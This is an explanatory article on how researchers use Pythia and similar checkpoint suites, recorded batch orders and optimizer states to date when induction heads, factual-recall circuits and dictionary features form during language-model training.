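# Dating when structures form inside language models, using training checkpoints and recorded data order

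## Checkpoints, batches and the structures that form during training

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or word fragment) that could come next. These probabilities depend on the network's weights, which are millions or billions of adjustable numbers. The weights start out random, and training changes them a little at a time to improve the predictions. By the end, some parts of the network have recognisable functions, such as copying patterns that repeat within a text or supplying the capital of a country.

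Most developers publish only the final weights or nothing. A few also publish checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at intermediate steps, and a record of the text used at each step, as Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) did in *Pythia*. Using both, researchers can work out roughly when a part of the network formed and look up what text the model was training on at the time.

### One training step

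Each training step uses one batch, a set of text sequences of equal length. Biderman and colleagues trained Pythia models of every size on batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens each, or 2,097,152 tokens per step. At every position in every sequence, the model outputs a probability for each possible next token. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually follows. A probability of one half gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of 1% gives 4.6. The loss is the average penalty over the batch.

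The program then calculates, for each weight, how steeply the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Together, these slopes form the gradient. Moving every weight a short way against its slope lowers the loss on this batch, and the learning rate sets how far to move. Plain gradient descent just multiplies the gradient by the learning rate and subtracts the result from the weights.

Language models mostly train with something more elaborate. Most open models come from pretraining with an optimizer called Adam, as Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026) note in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, and a close variant, AdamW, is the standard choice. (A newer optimizer, Muon, has a place in some frontier recipes, among them the Kimi K2 line, according to *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026).) Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, gave each weight two running averages,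 one of its gradient (m) and one of its squared gradient (v). At step t, with gradient g, the update runs:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

m̂ = m / (1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ = v / (1 − β₂ᵗ)

weight ← weight − α · m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

Here α is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The third line corrects both averages, which start at zero and would otherwise be too small in the first steps. The suggested defaults are α = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, so m mostly reflects the last ten or so steps and v the last thousand. Because the rule divides by the typical size of the gradient, multiplying every gradient by a hundred would hardly change the update, and α is roughly the furthest a weight can move in one step.

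A small example shows why the averages matter. Suppose a weight's gradient is 0.2 at the first step and −0.1 at the second. After the first step, m is 0.02 and v is 0.00004. Their corrected values are 0.2 and 0.04, and the weight goes down by 0.001. At the second step, plain gradient descent would move the weight back up, but Adam's average gradient is still positive. The corrected m is about 0.042, the square root of the corrected v is about 0.158, and the weight goes down again, by about 0.00027. If someone had saved only the weight after the first step and restarted training with fresh averages, the same second gradient would have moved the weight up by 0.001, nearly four times the size of the actual decrease.

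The two averages and the step count make up the optimizer state. A checkpoint that holds only weights is enough to measure the model, but continuing the same training run also requires the optimizer state, which adds two numbers for every weight.

### Warm-up, decay and seeds

The learning rate rarely stays constant. In most runs it climbs from near zero over an initial stretch, the warm-up, and falls again later, which is the decay. (AdamW also has "weight decay", a slight shrinking of the weights at every step. The two have nothing to do with each other beyond the word.)

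Learning-rate warm-up visibly affects early training. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2024), in *Analyzing & Reducing the Need for Learning Rate Warmup in GPT Training*, trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights for 5,000 steps with and without warm-up. The run without it improved faster at first, then fell behind and never caught up. They attribute this partly to the examples in early batches all pushing the weights in similar directions, which changes the network's internals too fast. *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?* (2024) attributes more of the problem to the initial curvature of the loss, which makes large steps unstable, and adds that Adam's averages can carry the instability forward. Under either explanation, the first few thousand steps are unusual for reasons unrelated to the training text.

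Decay comes in two common shapes. Under the cosine schedule the rate follows half a cosine wave from its peak to its minimum, which *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) writes as

α(t) = α_min + ½(α_max − α_min)(1 + cos(π(t − T_w)/(T − T_w)))

where T_w is the length of the warm-up and T is the planned length of the whole run. Since T is in the formula, the rate at a given step depends on when the developers intended to stop. Ignoring warm-up and with a minimum of zero, a run planned for 100,000 steps is at half its peak rate at step 50,000, while a run planned for 200,000 steps is still at 85%. The warmup-stable-decay schedule instead holds the rate constant after warm-up and lowers it only in a final stretch, which can begin at any point. Cosine was the earlier standard, and mainstream pretraining projects have since taken up the newer schedule, according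 to *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026). Stretches like these, which the optimizer's behaviour sets apart and the content of the data does not, are optimization phases.

The seed is the number that fixes a training run's random choices, usually the starting weights and the shuffled order of the training data. Two runs with different seeds may therefore differ in both, making it hard to tell which one mattered.

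In principle, the same code, seed and data give the same model, but in practice graphics processors may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding errors. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) compares two branches of training continued from one checkpoint. The only difference was that one branch had its weight decay tripled for 200 steps. Both branches restored the same optimizer state and used the same seed and precomputed batches. Before any measurements, two runs of the unaltered branch from each of three checkpoints, early, midway and late in training, had to match to the last bit.

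### What forms inside the model

The network turns each token into a vector, a list of 512 numbers in the smallest Pythia model and 5,120 in the largest. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. An internal representation is the vector at a given position after a given layer. At first the vector encodes little more than the token's identity, and the layers gradually add information about the context.

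Attention heads and MLPs do the adding. Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a query, compares it with the keys at that position and every earlier one, and copies information mainly from the positions whose keys match the query well. Researchers say that the head "attends" to those positions. MLPs transform the vector at each position separately. The smallest Pythia model has 48 attention heads and the largest has 1,440. Researchers say that a structure has formed when some of these components, which began as random numbers, have come to perform an identifiable computation.

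**Induction heads** are the best-studied case. If a text contains the tokens A B and later A again, a sensible guess for the next token is B. The position holding the second A has no direct way to find B, because the vectors for A and B start out with nothing in common. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, give this as the reason the task takes two layers.

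In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one just before it and copies information about that token into the current position. The vector at B then carries the information "preceded by A". In a later layer, the induction head at the second A matches its query against positions marked "preceded by A". It matches the first B and copies B's identity to the current position, which raises the probability of B as the next token. Elhage and colleagues worked this out in 2021 for small two-layer models in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on the inner workings of such networks. They described taking the key from tokens shifted one place back as the central trick.

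The rule works for any A and B. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head makes "sat on the mat" more likely, and it does the same with nonsense. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, used this property to define induction heads. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, where knowledge of English doesn't help, an induction head must attend to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current token, and make that token more likely. They also proposed that such heads account for most in-context learning, the tendency of predictions to improve as a text goes on. Their evidence was causal in small attention-only models and mostly correlational in large ones.

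In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a second set of heads that copy whole words or concepts, in addition to the heads that copy individual tokens. When they disabled the token-level heads, models paraphrased passages they would otherwise have repeated verbatim.

**Factual recall** is the other running example. Given the prompt "The capital of France is", the model should put a high probability on "Paris". France is the subject, "capital of" is the relation and Paris is the object. The prompt doesn't contain "Paris", so the model has to produce it from information stored in its weights.

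Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how GPT-2 and GPT-J recall facts, using about 1,200 prompts for each model that it already completed correctly. They found that MLPs in the early layers first add facts about the subject to the vector at the subject's last token. When the researchers translated that vector back into tokens, close to half of the top 50 were related to the subject. Information about the relation then reaches the last position in the prompt, and finally attention heads in the upper layers extract the matching attribute from the subject's vector. To check this order, the researchers cut the links from the last position to the other words, a few layers at a time. Cutting the links to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Cutting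 the links to the remaining words lowered it by 35% to 45%, in earlier layers.

Heads don't divide the work as neatly as the three steps suggest. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes some heads that respond to the subject and promote its attributes whatever the prompt asks for, and others that respond to the relation and promote many capital cities whatever the country. The model outputs Paris because both kinds of head promote it.

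A model can learn that Paris is the capital of France only if some of its training text connects the two. An induction head can form from almost any text, because nearly all text contains repetition and copying helps the model predict repeated text.

### Why the final weights are not enough

Taking apart a finished model shows which structures it has, but not when they formed or in what order. For example, Muşat and colleagues reduced the induction head to three adjustable numbers, one for attending to the preceding item, one for finding the match and one for producing the answer. They proved that, under simplifying assumptions, the three always emerge in a fixed sequence. The finished model doesn't show this sequence because all three are present by the end of training.

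Some structures disappear before training ends. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe induction heads that later turn into heads of another type, and small models trained on artificial data in which in-context learning appears and then fades while the loss is still falling. They also point out a limit of the usual test, which is to disable a component and see what breaks. Disabling an induction head in the finished model shows that the behaviour depends on it now, but not whether the head's formation gave rise to the behaviour.

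Saphra's essay *Interpretability Creationism*, published in The Gradient, compares studying only a model's final weights to studying biology without evolution. It advises running the same analysis on earlier checkpoints as well, but grants that some simple claims need no history, such as the claim that a certain neuron responds to a certain property of the text.

With a series of checkpoints, researchers can find two training steps between which a structure, such as an induction head, formed. For most of training, neighbouring Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, and the model trains on about a million sequences, or 2.1 billion tokens, between them. If the record of the data is complete, anyone can list those sequences.

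### The question

If a structure is missing from one checkpoint and present in the next, the text the model trained on in between may have caused it to form, or it might have formed at that point even on other text.

The batches were not all that changed over those 1,000 steps. The model had also trained on more text in total, regardless of its content. The learning rate may have changed, and the optimizer's running averages had been updated with another thousand gradients. The structure may have been nearly complete before the interval began, so that almost any batch would have finished it. The timing may also be due to the random seed. These possibilities predict different results when training resumes from the earlier checkpoint on other batches. According to *Rewriting History* (2025), such a run requires the weights and optimizer state at the starting step, a full specification of the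 training procedure, and the batches in order.

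## How a released record shows what the model read at each step

The research group EleutherAI trained the Pythia models on the Pile, a collection of English documents it assembled from 22 sources, including research papers, novels, web pages and computer code. It trained each original model size twice, once on the standard Pile and once on a deduplicated version that leaves out near-copies of other documents. Both versions are public and already converted to tokens. Biderman and colleagues also released a script that rebuilds the dataloader, the program that feeds batches to the model, so anyone can see what a Pythia model trained on at, say, step 70,000.

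### From documents to batches

An email might run to 200 tokens and a novel to 100,000, but every sequence in a batch must have the same length. In *Batch Viewer*, a thread on Pythia's public issue tracker, prakharg24 (2023) asked how the developers had handled this. Hailey Schoelkopf, one of the developers, replied that the training code shuffles the documents, joins them end to end and cuts the result into sequences of 2,049 tokens, regardless of where documents begin or end. With this method, called packing, a sequence can contain the last page of a novel, several emails and half a court ruling, and attention heads can attend from one document to another within it.

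Each sequence has 2,049 tokens rather than 2,048 because the model predicts each token from the ones before it. The first 2,048 tokens are the input, and the last 2,048 are the tokens it should predict.

Packing makes the content of a sequence depend on the shuffle. Take three documents, A with five tokens, B with three and C with four, and cut them into sequences of four. In the order B, A, C the sequences are:

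b1 b2 b3 a1 | a2 a3 a4 a5 | c1 c2 c3 c4

In the order A, C, B they are:

a1 a2 a3 a4 | a5 c1 c2 c3 | c4 b1 b2 b3

Document C stays in one sequence when the documents are ordered B, A, C, but it is split between sequences when they are ordered A, C, B. If c1 and c4 are the same word, an induction head could use the repetition only in the model trained on B, A, C, because only that order puts both words in the same sequence.

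This complicates comparisons between seeds. For *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine more runs at each of five Pythia sizes, each with its own seed. Each seed shuffles the documents differently before packing, so each run has sequences that exist in no other run. They therefore prefer the term "batch composition" to "data order". A researcher can find when another run reached a particular document, but not a particular sequence, and the two runs may have cut the document in different places.

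### Looking up a step

The training code doesn't copy the whole corpus each time it shuffles. It saves lists of positions, called indexes, and reads the text through them. EleutherAI's *Pile Preshuffled Seeds* contains three such files for each of ten seeds:

- The document index gives the order of the documents.
- The sample index gives the document and position where each packed sequence begins.
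- The shuffle index gives the order in which the sequences go to the model, since the code shuffles once more after packing.

To find the thousandth sequence of a run, the program reads the thousandth entry of the shuffle index, which is the number of a packed sequence. It looks up that number in the sample index to get a starting point, and reads 2,049 tokens from there, moving on to the next document in the document index whenever one runs out. The filenames state a length of 147,164,160 sequences. A full run uses 146,432,000, so the code asked for exactly 0.5% more than it needed. (All ten sets also have the seed 1234 in their filenames, because it is the base seed. Only the folder names tell the seeds apart.)

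There is an easier route. EleutherAI also offers the sequences already laid out in training order, and for these files Schoelkopf gave a one-line rule in the *Batch Viewer* thread. Counting from zero, sequence j of step k is at position

k × 1,024 + j

The checkpoint labelled step 5,000 has had 5,000 updates, from batches 0 to 4,999. Training from there to the step 6,000 checkpoint uses batches 5,000 to 5,999, or positions 5,120,000 to 6,143,999. Off-by-one errors are easy to make here, and a user has proposed a correction to the script's documentation on this point.

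The user downloads the files in pieces, merges them with one script, and runs another, the batch viewer, with the first and last training steps to inspect. Pythia's instructions, as copied in March 2025 by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, list the commands. At two bytes per token, 300 billion tokens take up 600 gigabytes, which is too much for many laptops.

The viewer returns only tokens. Schoelkopf explained that tokenizing the Pile discarded the labels identifying each document's source. To find out how much code or how many arXiv papers a batch contained, researchers have to classify the text or match it against the original Pile.

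### Steps, tokens and checkpoints

Every Pythia model trained for 143,000 steps on batches of the same size, so a full run comes to

2,097,152 tokens per step × 143,000 steps = 299,892,736,000 tokens

Each model has 154 checkpoints. One is the untrained model at step 0, ten are at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512, and the other 143 are at every thousandth step from 1,000 to 143,000. Neighbouring late checkpoints are 1,024,000 training sequences apart, compared with 262,144 for the checkpoints at steps 256 and 512.

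The checkpoints are evenly spaced after step 1,000, but the earlier intervals add proportionally more text. The total amount of text the model has read doubles from step 1,000 to step 2,000 and grows by 0.7% from step 142,000 to the end. A structure that forms within the first few thousand steps, when the model is changing fastest, may go from absent to complete between two checkpoints.

*Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints*, released in 2026, repeats the first 10,000 steps of training for the 160M architecture, with a checkpoint every 50 steps through an early window. The standard spacing was too coarse to show a temporary dip in accuracy on a task about identifying which of two named people received something. With 50-step spacing, each interval holds 51,200 sequences, a twentieth of the usual number. But the new run used its own seed and streamed the deduplicated Pile, so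 the published Pythia order presumably doesn't describe its batches. A date from the new run can't be assumed to hold for the original.

### What other suites provide

Few suites have all the parts Pythia has. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten GPT-2 runs by Karamcheti and colleagues, at two sizes with 600 checkpoints each. They also mention ten Llama-2-7B runs by Madaan and colleagues, whose 21 intermediate checkpoints never became public. The table compares the most relevant suites. M and B stand for millions and billions of weights.

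| Suite | Sizes | Seeds | Checkpoints | Optimizer states | Order of batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Eight from 70M to 12B; 14M and 31M added later | One | 154 per model: steps 0, 1, 2, 4 … 512, then every 1,000 | All 154 at 1B; uneven elsewhere | Public, but doubtful at 2.8B |
| PolyPythias | 14M, 31M, 70M, 160M, 410M | Nine added, ten in all | The same 154 per run | All 154 for 31M seed 7, for example | Public for each seed |
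| OLMo 2 | 1B, 7B, 13B, 32B | One for the main stage, several for the last | Mostly every 1,000 steps | Public for at least 7B and 13B | Should follow from the public data, code and seed |
| Olmo 3 | 7B, 32B | One for the main stage | Mostly every 1,000 steps | Probably, in the training-format files | Should follow from the public data, code and seed |
| DataDecide | 14 from 4M to 1B, each on 25 corpora | Three | More than 30,000 in all | None known | Probably recoverable from corpus, code and seed |
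| MultiBERTs | One (BERT-base, 110M) | 25 | 28 for each of five runs | None known | No record known |

The Allen Institute for AI trained OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and DataDecide. The OLMo models were trained on trillions of tokens, which is much closer to current practice than Pythia's 300 billion. The main stage of OLMo 2 7B used about 4.2 million tokens per step, so a gap of 1,000 steps covers twice as much text as in Pythia.

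Models in both OLMo suites are trained in a long main stage on a broad data mixture, then a shorter stage on more selective data. The step count restarts from zero in the second stage, so a step number is ambiguous without its stage. For the 7B model of OLMo 2, the developers ran the last stage three times with different data orders and averaged the resulting weights, so no single sequence of batches produced the finished model.

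DataDecide varies the training corpus. It has 1,050 models, covering 25 corpora, 14 sizes and three seeds, though most of the extra seeds stop a quarter of the way through training. The suite is useful for testing whether a structure forms earlier on one kind of text than on another, but less useful for finding the particular batches responsible.

MultiBERTs, a suite of 25 BERT training runs, is the weakest case because it has intermediate checkpoints for only five runs and appears to have been released without a record of the batches. BERT is an older kind of language model that fills in blanked-out words using the text on both sides. The runs use different starting weights and shuffles, so researchers can use the five with checkpoints to see how much the date of a change varies between seeds, but they can't connect those dates to batches.

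PolyPythias comes closest to allowing both. Its main runs change the starting weights and the batches together, but EleutherAI's *Pythia-31M-seed7 GPT-NeoX Checkpoints* notes that the 160M size also has variants that change only the weights or only the batches. The main limitation of PolyPythias is that its largest model has only 410 million weights.

### When the record and the checkpoints disagree

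A lookup returns text whether or not the model trained on it. If someone pairs a checkpoint with the wrong index, the batch viewer will still print sequences that look right.

This may be the situation with Pythia 2.8B. In *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) measured how much training on a batch improves a model's predictions of that batch, which requires knowing exactly when the model trained on it. They left out the 2.8B model because they found "a potential mismatch" between its checkpoints and the data order, but they don't say what the mismatch might be. Until this is resolved, any claim that ties a change in Pythia 2.8B to particular batches is poorly supported. Dates measured from its checkpoints alone are unaffected because they don't depend on the data order.

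One way to settle which data a model read is to train it again. *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, an account on a personal website, describes resuming training from the published step 0 checkpoint on different data, including the standard and deduplicated Pile, and comparing the results with the published checkpoints. Choosing the starting point took some work because the author found five generations of the 2.8B model online.

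A check that needs less computation may be possible. *The archai of palimpsestic memorization* (Potts, 2026) describes a test by Kuditipudi, Huang, Zhu and colleagues for whether one language model derives from another. The test measures the correlation between the first model's data order and the probabilities that the second model gives to the same training examples, and it works with only part of the order. Researchers could presumably apply it to a single model and its own supposed record, since the right order should produce a correlation that an unrelated order would not.

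**Some models have moved to different download pages.** Until 27 February 2026, the download page for Pythia 14M held a model trained on the deduplicated Pile, according to EleutherAI's *Pythia-14M*. That model has moved, and the page now holds one trained on the standard Pile. Anyone who downloaded the model before that date and looked up its batches in the standard Pile was reading the wrong text. An unsigned 2026 note, *Pythia: what the released paths let us see*, reports the same mix-up at 31M and shows that it also affected PolyPythias. At these two sizes, the evaluations labelled seed 0 came from the deduplicated models and those labelled seeds 1 to 9 came from standard ones, so comparisons between seed 0 and the others reflect a different corpus as well as a different seed. The three larger sizes don't have this problem.

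**Some step labels in the first version of Pythia are twice the actual number of steps.** EleutherAI retrained the suite in 2023 to fix inconsistencies and kept the earlier models online as "v0". Three of these, at 160M, 410M and 1.4B, used batches twice as large and ran for 71,500 steps. EleutherAI doubled their labels so that equal labels would mean equal amounts of text. Their checkpoints labelled step 1,000 therefore had only 500 updates, which matters to anyone separating the effect of the amount of text from that of the number of updates.

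**Users have reported missing or faulty checkpoints.** Ecosyste.ms' *EleutherAI/pythia issues and pull requests* lists missing files for the 12B model at steps 4,000 and 32,000, a possible error in the deduplicated 12B model at step 32,000, and a missing checkpoint for the 6.9B model. The developers closed all of these reports. Another user found that the weights at steps 0 and 1 were identical in every Pythia model. This may not be a fault, because if the learning rate warms up from zero, the first update leaves the weights unchanged.

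Even the retrained suite isn't perfectly uniform across sizes. According to the 2026 note, the 6.9B and 12B models drew their starting weights differently from the smaller ones because a setting was missing from their configuration files. EleutherAI trained the 1B model in a different 16-bit number format after the usual one led to a loss spike late in training. If a structure forms at a different step in one of these models, the reason could be the model's size or one of these differences.

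### Repeated text and missing boundaries

The deduplicated Pile has about 207 billion tokens, too few for a run of 300 billion, so the deduplicated models go through it about one and a half times. After the first pass, a batch may contain documents that the model has already read. Lesci and colleagues point out that the second pass contains the same documents but not necessarily the same sequences, because of packing. Searching the record for an exact copy of a sequence can therefore miss an earlier point where the model read the same text.

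It isn't entirely clear where the second pass starts. At 2,097,152 tokens per step, 207 billion tokens would last until about step 98,700. Lesci and colleagues put the boundary at about step 95,000, or 199 billion tokens. The difference doesn't matter for a structure that forms in the first tenth of training. But if a model first recalls a fact at step 97,000, the location of the boundary determines whether the batch before that step could have been the model's second exposure to the relevant document. The saved indexes are a better guide than either estimate.

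By contrast, Biderman and colleagues count 334 billion tokens in the standard Pile, so a run would end with about a tenth of them unused. A document's presence in the Pile therefore doesn't prove that a standard Pythia model trained on it. Biderman and colleagues urge researchers to count occurrences through the dataloader, not in the corpus.

Sources also disagree about what separates one document from the next. In the *Batch Viewer* thread, Schoelkopf said that a special end-of-document token marks each boundary. Several users then found no such tokens in the published files, including Pietro Lesci, who checked a sample of 100,000. He later wrote that he considered it confirmed that the Pythia runs had not used the token, and Lesci and colleagues describe the training data that way. So the model had no explicit signal of where one document ended and the next began, and a researcher reading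 a batch has to guess the boundaries from the text, which affects counts such as how often a phrase repeats within one document.

### Missing optimizer states

Resuming training on other text requires the optimizer state as well as the record of batches. The March 2025 copy of Pythia's instructions offers optimizer states for the final step only, citing file size and low expected demand, and gives email as the way to request others. Size is a real obstacle, since at four bytes per number, Adam's two averages for the 12B model take up about 95 gigabytes per checkpoint, or nearly 15 terabytes for all 154.

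Those instructions are now at least partly out of date. EleutherAI's *Pythia-1B GPT-NeoX Checkpoints* provides the optimizer state at all 154 steps, in the format of the original training code, and the files for PolyPythias 31M seed 7 are just as complete. The 2026 note found that coverage and naming still vary between models. The files it sampled also contained the position in the learning-rate schedule and the state of the random number generators, both of which a faithful replay needs. The note cautions that even with all the files, training may not continue as it did originally, and suggests checking this by replaying a single step and comparing the loss and the resulting weights with the originals.

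## Turning repeated measurements into a date of formation

To date a structure, researchers run the same measurement on every checkpoint, plot the results against training steps and choose a point on the curve. Different measurements can give very different dates for what sounds like the same structure. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) reports that induction heads emerge in most Pythia models soon after 2 billion tokens, or about step 950. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) reports that most features in Pythia-6.9B that respond to the same kind of repetition as induction heads appear between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Both results may be right, because the two groups measured different objects, attention heads and features, in different ways.

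### Scores for attention heads and for the use of context

To score heads for induction, Olsson and colleagues drew 25 random tokens, leaving out the most and least common ones, and repeated the sequence four times after a start marker. Let A(i, j) be the share of its attention that a head pays from position i to position j, so that the shares from each position add up to 1. The prefix-matching score is

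PM = (1/|P|) · Σ A(i, j), summed over all pairs (i, j) in P

where P contains every pair in which j comes right after an earlier copy of the token at i. In the sequence A B C A B C, the pairs are (4, 2), (5, 3) and (6, 4). A head that puts 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 of its attention there scores 0.8. Olsson and colleagues averaged the score over ten random sequences.

The highest possible score depends on the details. With two copies of the sequence, a perfect head scores 1. With four copies there are 150 pairs but only 75 positions to attend from, so a plain average over pairs can't exceed 0.5. Code that first adds up the shares at each position can reach 1. A threshold of 0.4 would therefore be strict in one program and lenient in another. (One line of the paper's appendix also has "preceded" where it should have "followed", which would make the score measure attention to the wrong token.)

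The prefix-matching score measures only where a head attends. Olsson and colleagues used a separate copying score to measure whether the head makes the attended token more likely. It compares how much the head raises that token's logit (the raw number from which the model computes the token's probability) with how much it raises the logits of other tokens. In models with more than 16 layers, a few heads scored well on prefix matching but negatively on copying, so someone who tracked only prefix matching could date the formation of a head that suppresses repetition.

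The in-context learning score measures the whole model. It is

ICL = L₅₀₀ − L₅₀

where L₅₀₀ is the average loss at the 500th token of a text and L₅₀ the average loss at the 50th. Olsson and colleagues used 10,000 texts of 512 tokens. In their models the score went from about −0.15 or weaker to about −0.4 within a short stretch of training and then stayed there. A score of −0.4 means that the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, taking the geometric average. They chose the two positions somewhat arbitrarily and found that other choices led to the same conclusions.

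Because the score is a difference, it can stay flat while the model changes a lot. Losses of 4.0 and 3.6 give −0.4, and so do losses of 3.0 and 2.6 later in training. Olsson and colleagues warn that the model may need new mechanisms to keep the gap constant as the early loss falls. The score can also improve because the model has got worse. When Olsson and colleagues disabled heads other than induction heads in small models, in-context learning usually appeared to increase, apparently because the context helped more with tokens the model could no longer predict in the ordinary way.

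### Probes, and why a model's answers can lag behind

A probe learns to predict a label, such as whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, from the vectors that a checkpoint produces for the sentence. Researchers measure the probe's accuracy on sentences it wasn't trained on. They train a new probe at each checkpoint because the vectors change as the model trains.

High accuracy may owe more to the probe than to the model. Even at step 0, the vector at a word depends on which word it is, so a probe with enough examples could simply learn a list of plural nouns. One remedy is to measure how many examples the probe needs, by treating it as a way of compressing the labels. Take 1,024 sentences with two equally common labels. Without any information about the sentences, transmitting the labels costs one bit each, or 1,024 bits. Now pay full price for the first 64, train a probe on them,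 and use its probabilities to encode the next 64. Then retrain on all 128, encode the next 128, and continue. The description length is

64 + Σ −log₂ p(label), summed over the remaining 960 labels

where p(label) is the probability that the probe gave to the correct label before training on it. A probability of 0.5 costs one bit and a probability of 0.99 costs 0.014 bits. Two checkpoints may both end up at 95% accuracy, but if one needs 100 examples to get there and the other 800, the first has a shorter description length. The measure can therefore keep changing after accuracy has levelled off. It still doesn't establish that the model uses the property.

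To check their probes, He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, ran the same probe at step 0, another on the prompt's tokens alone, and another on random numbers. For most probes, they also never split prompts with the same noun between the training and test sets, so that memorizing nouns wouldn't help.

Their main interest was in a problem with dating abilities from a model's answers. The last step in a language model multiplies the final vector h by the readout, a matrix with one row w for each token in the vocabulary. Token v gets the logit h · w_v. Between two checkpoints, the logit changes by

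Δh · w_v + h · Δw_v + Δh · Δw_v

The first term comes from the change in the vector, the second from the change in the readout, and the third from both. The model's output depends only on their sum. Given the prompt "The keys to the cabinet", Pythia-1B at step 1,000 gives "is" a higher probability than "are". Feeding the same vector into the readout from the end of training gives "are" the higher probability.

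In Pythia-6.9B, a probe could distinguish singular from plural subjects almost perfectly by step 512, while the model's choice of verb was still at chance. Dating number agreement from the model's answers therefore gives a later date than using a probe. Replacing a checkpoint's readout with the final one is a less reliable way to show this lag. The replacement raised Pythia-1B's accuracy at step 1,000 from 80% to 92.5%, but accuracy fell to 56.6% when He and colleagues rotated the final readout to match the step-1,000 readout as closely as possible.

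They also trained four models with 31 million weights on the first 10 billion tokens of Pythia's recorded data order, all from the same starting weights. Three differed only in the readout's learning rate, which was a quarter of the normal rate, normal, or four times normal. The lower the rate, the larger the early gap between what a probe could decode about how common the next token is and what the model's output expressed about it. The gap closed by step 2,048 in the slowest run and by step 1,024 in the others. Final losses were within 0.06 nats of each other (nats are units of loss based on natural logarithms). So a setting with little effect on the finished model changed when an ability became visible in its outputs. The evidence comes from one run per setting, and the readout makes up 42% of the weights in these models, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B.

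### Finding the circuit again at each checkpoint

A circuit is a small set of connections between attention heads and MLPs that can still perform a task when researchers corrupt everything else. One such task is to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Tigges and colleagues looked for the circuits behind this and three other tasks in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, at all 154 checkpoints. They used gradients to estimate how much corrupting each connection would reduce performance, ranked the connections, and searched for the smallest set that kept at least 80% of the full model's performance. These estimates are less accurate than corrupting the connections one at a time, but that would have taken far too long.

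Their method can't identify when a circuit starts to form. Before a model can do the task, its performance is so low that a more or less arbitrary set of connections may meet the threshold of 80% of that performance. Tigges and colleagues say that circuits from early checkpoints, where performance is poor, are generally not meaningful.

The same function can later pass from one head to another. In Pythia-160M, one head began copying the correct name after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion. A different head promoted the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", until another took over near the end of training. Performance on the tasks stayed roughly stable. For the task with the two names, generally more than 50% of the performance went through each step of the algorithm worked out from the final model, and these shares didn't shift dramatically when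 heads changed roles. Dating a particular head is therefore different from dating the function it performs, because a head that performs the function at the end of training may have acquired it long after the model did.

### Following a feature with a dictionary

Attention heads and MLPs are parts that the model's designers specified. Dictionary methods instead look for patterns in the vectors. A sparse autoencoder learns thousands of directions, which researchers call features, and rebuilds each vector from a few of them:

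f = σ(W_enc · a + b_enc)

â = W_dec · f + b_dec

Here a is the original vector, f lists the strength of each feature, σ sets most of those strengths to zero, and â is the reconstruction. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the text where it is strongest.

An autoencoder trained only on the final model will probably fail on the earliest checkpoints. Ge and colleagues found that most features change direction around step 1,000, and that their directions before and after are nearly perpendicular. An autoencoder detects a feature by taking the dot product of the model's activation vector with a fixed direction, and perpendicular directions have a dot product of zero. Suppose the feature for plural nouns points along (1, 0) in the final model but along (0, 1) at step 512. The vector (0, 3) at step 512 strongly marks a plural, but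 the final autoencoder computes 1 × 0 + 0 × 3 = 0. A curve built from these measurements would therefore show the feature appearing when it rotated toward its final direction, which is later than when it formed.

Training a separate autoencoder on each checkpoint creates a different problem. Features must be matched across autoencoders, because feature 812 in one is unrelated to feature 812 in the next. This matching is error-prone, as He and colleagues note, since autoencoders trained from different seeds learn partly different features.

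A crosscoder avoids this by training on all the chosen checkpoints together. For each token of text, it takes the vector aᶿ from every checkpoint θ and computes one shared list of feature strengths:

f = σ(Σ_θ W_encᶿ · aᶿ + b_enc)

âᶿ = W_decᶿ · f + b_decᶿ

Feature 812 now has a single strength for each token but its own direction, d₈₁₂ᶿ, at each checkpoint. Training minimizes

Σ_θ ‖aᶿ − âᶿ‖² + λ · Σ_θ Σ_i Ω(f_i · ‖d_iᶿ‖)

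The first part is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty for using many features. If a feature doesn't exist at step 512, a long direction there makes the reconstruction worse and adds to the penalty, so training shrinks it almost to zero. Plotting the length of a feature's direction, called its decoder norm, across checkpoints therefore gives a curve that can be used to date the feature's formation. Ge and colleagues compared this length with the error of probes trained to detect when each feature was active. The error tended to be smaller at checkpoints where the direction was longer, with an average correlation of −0.87.

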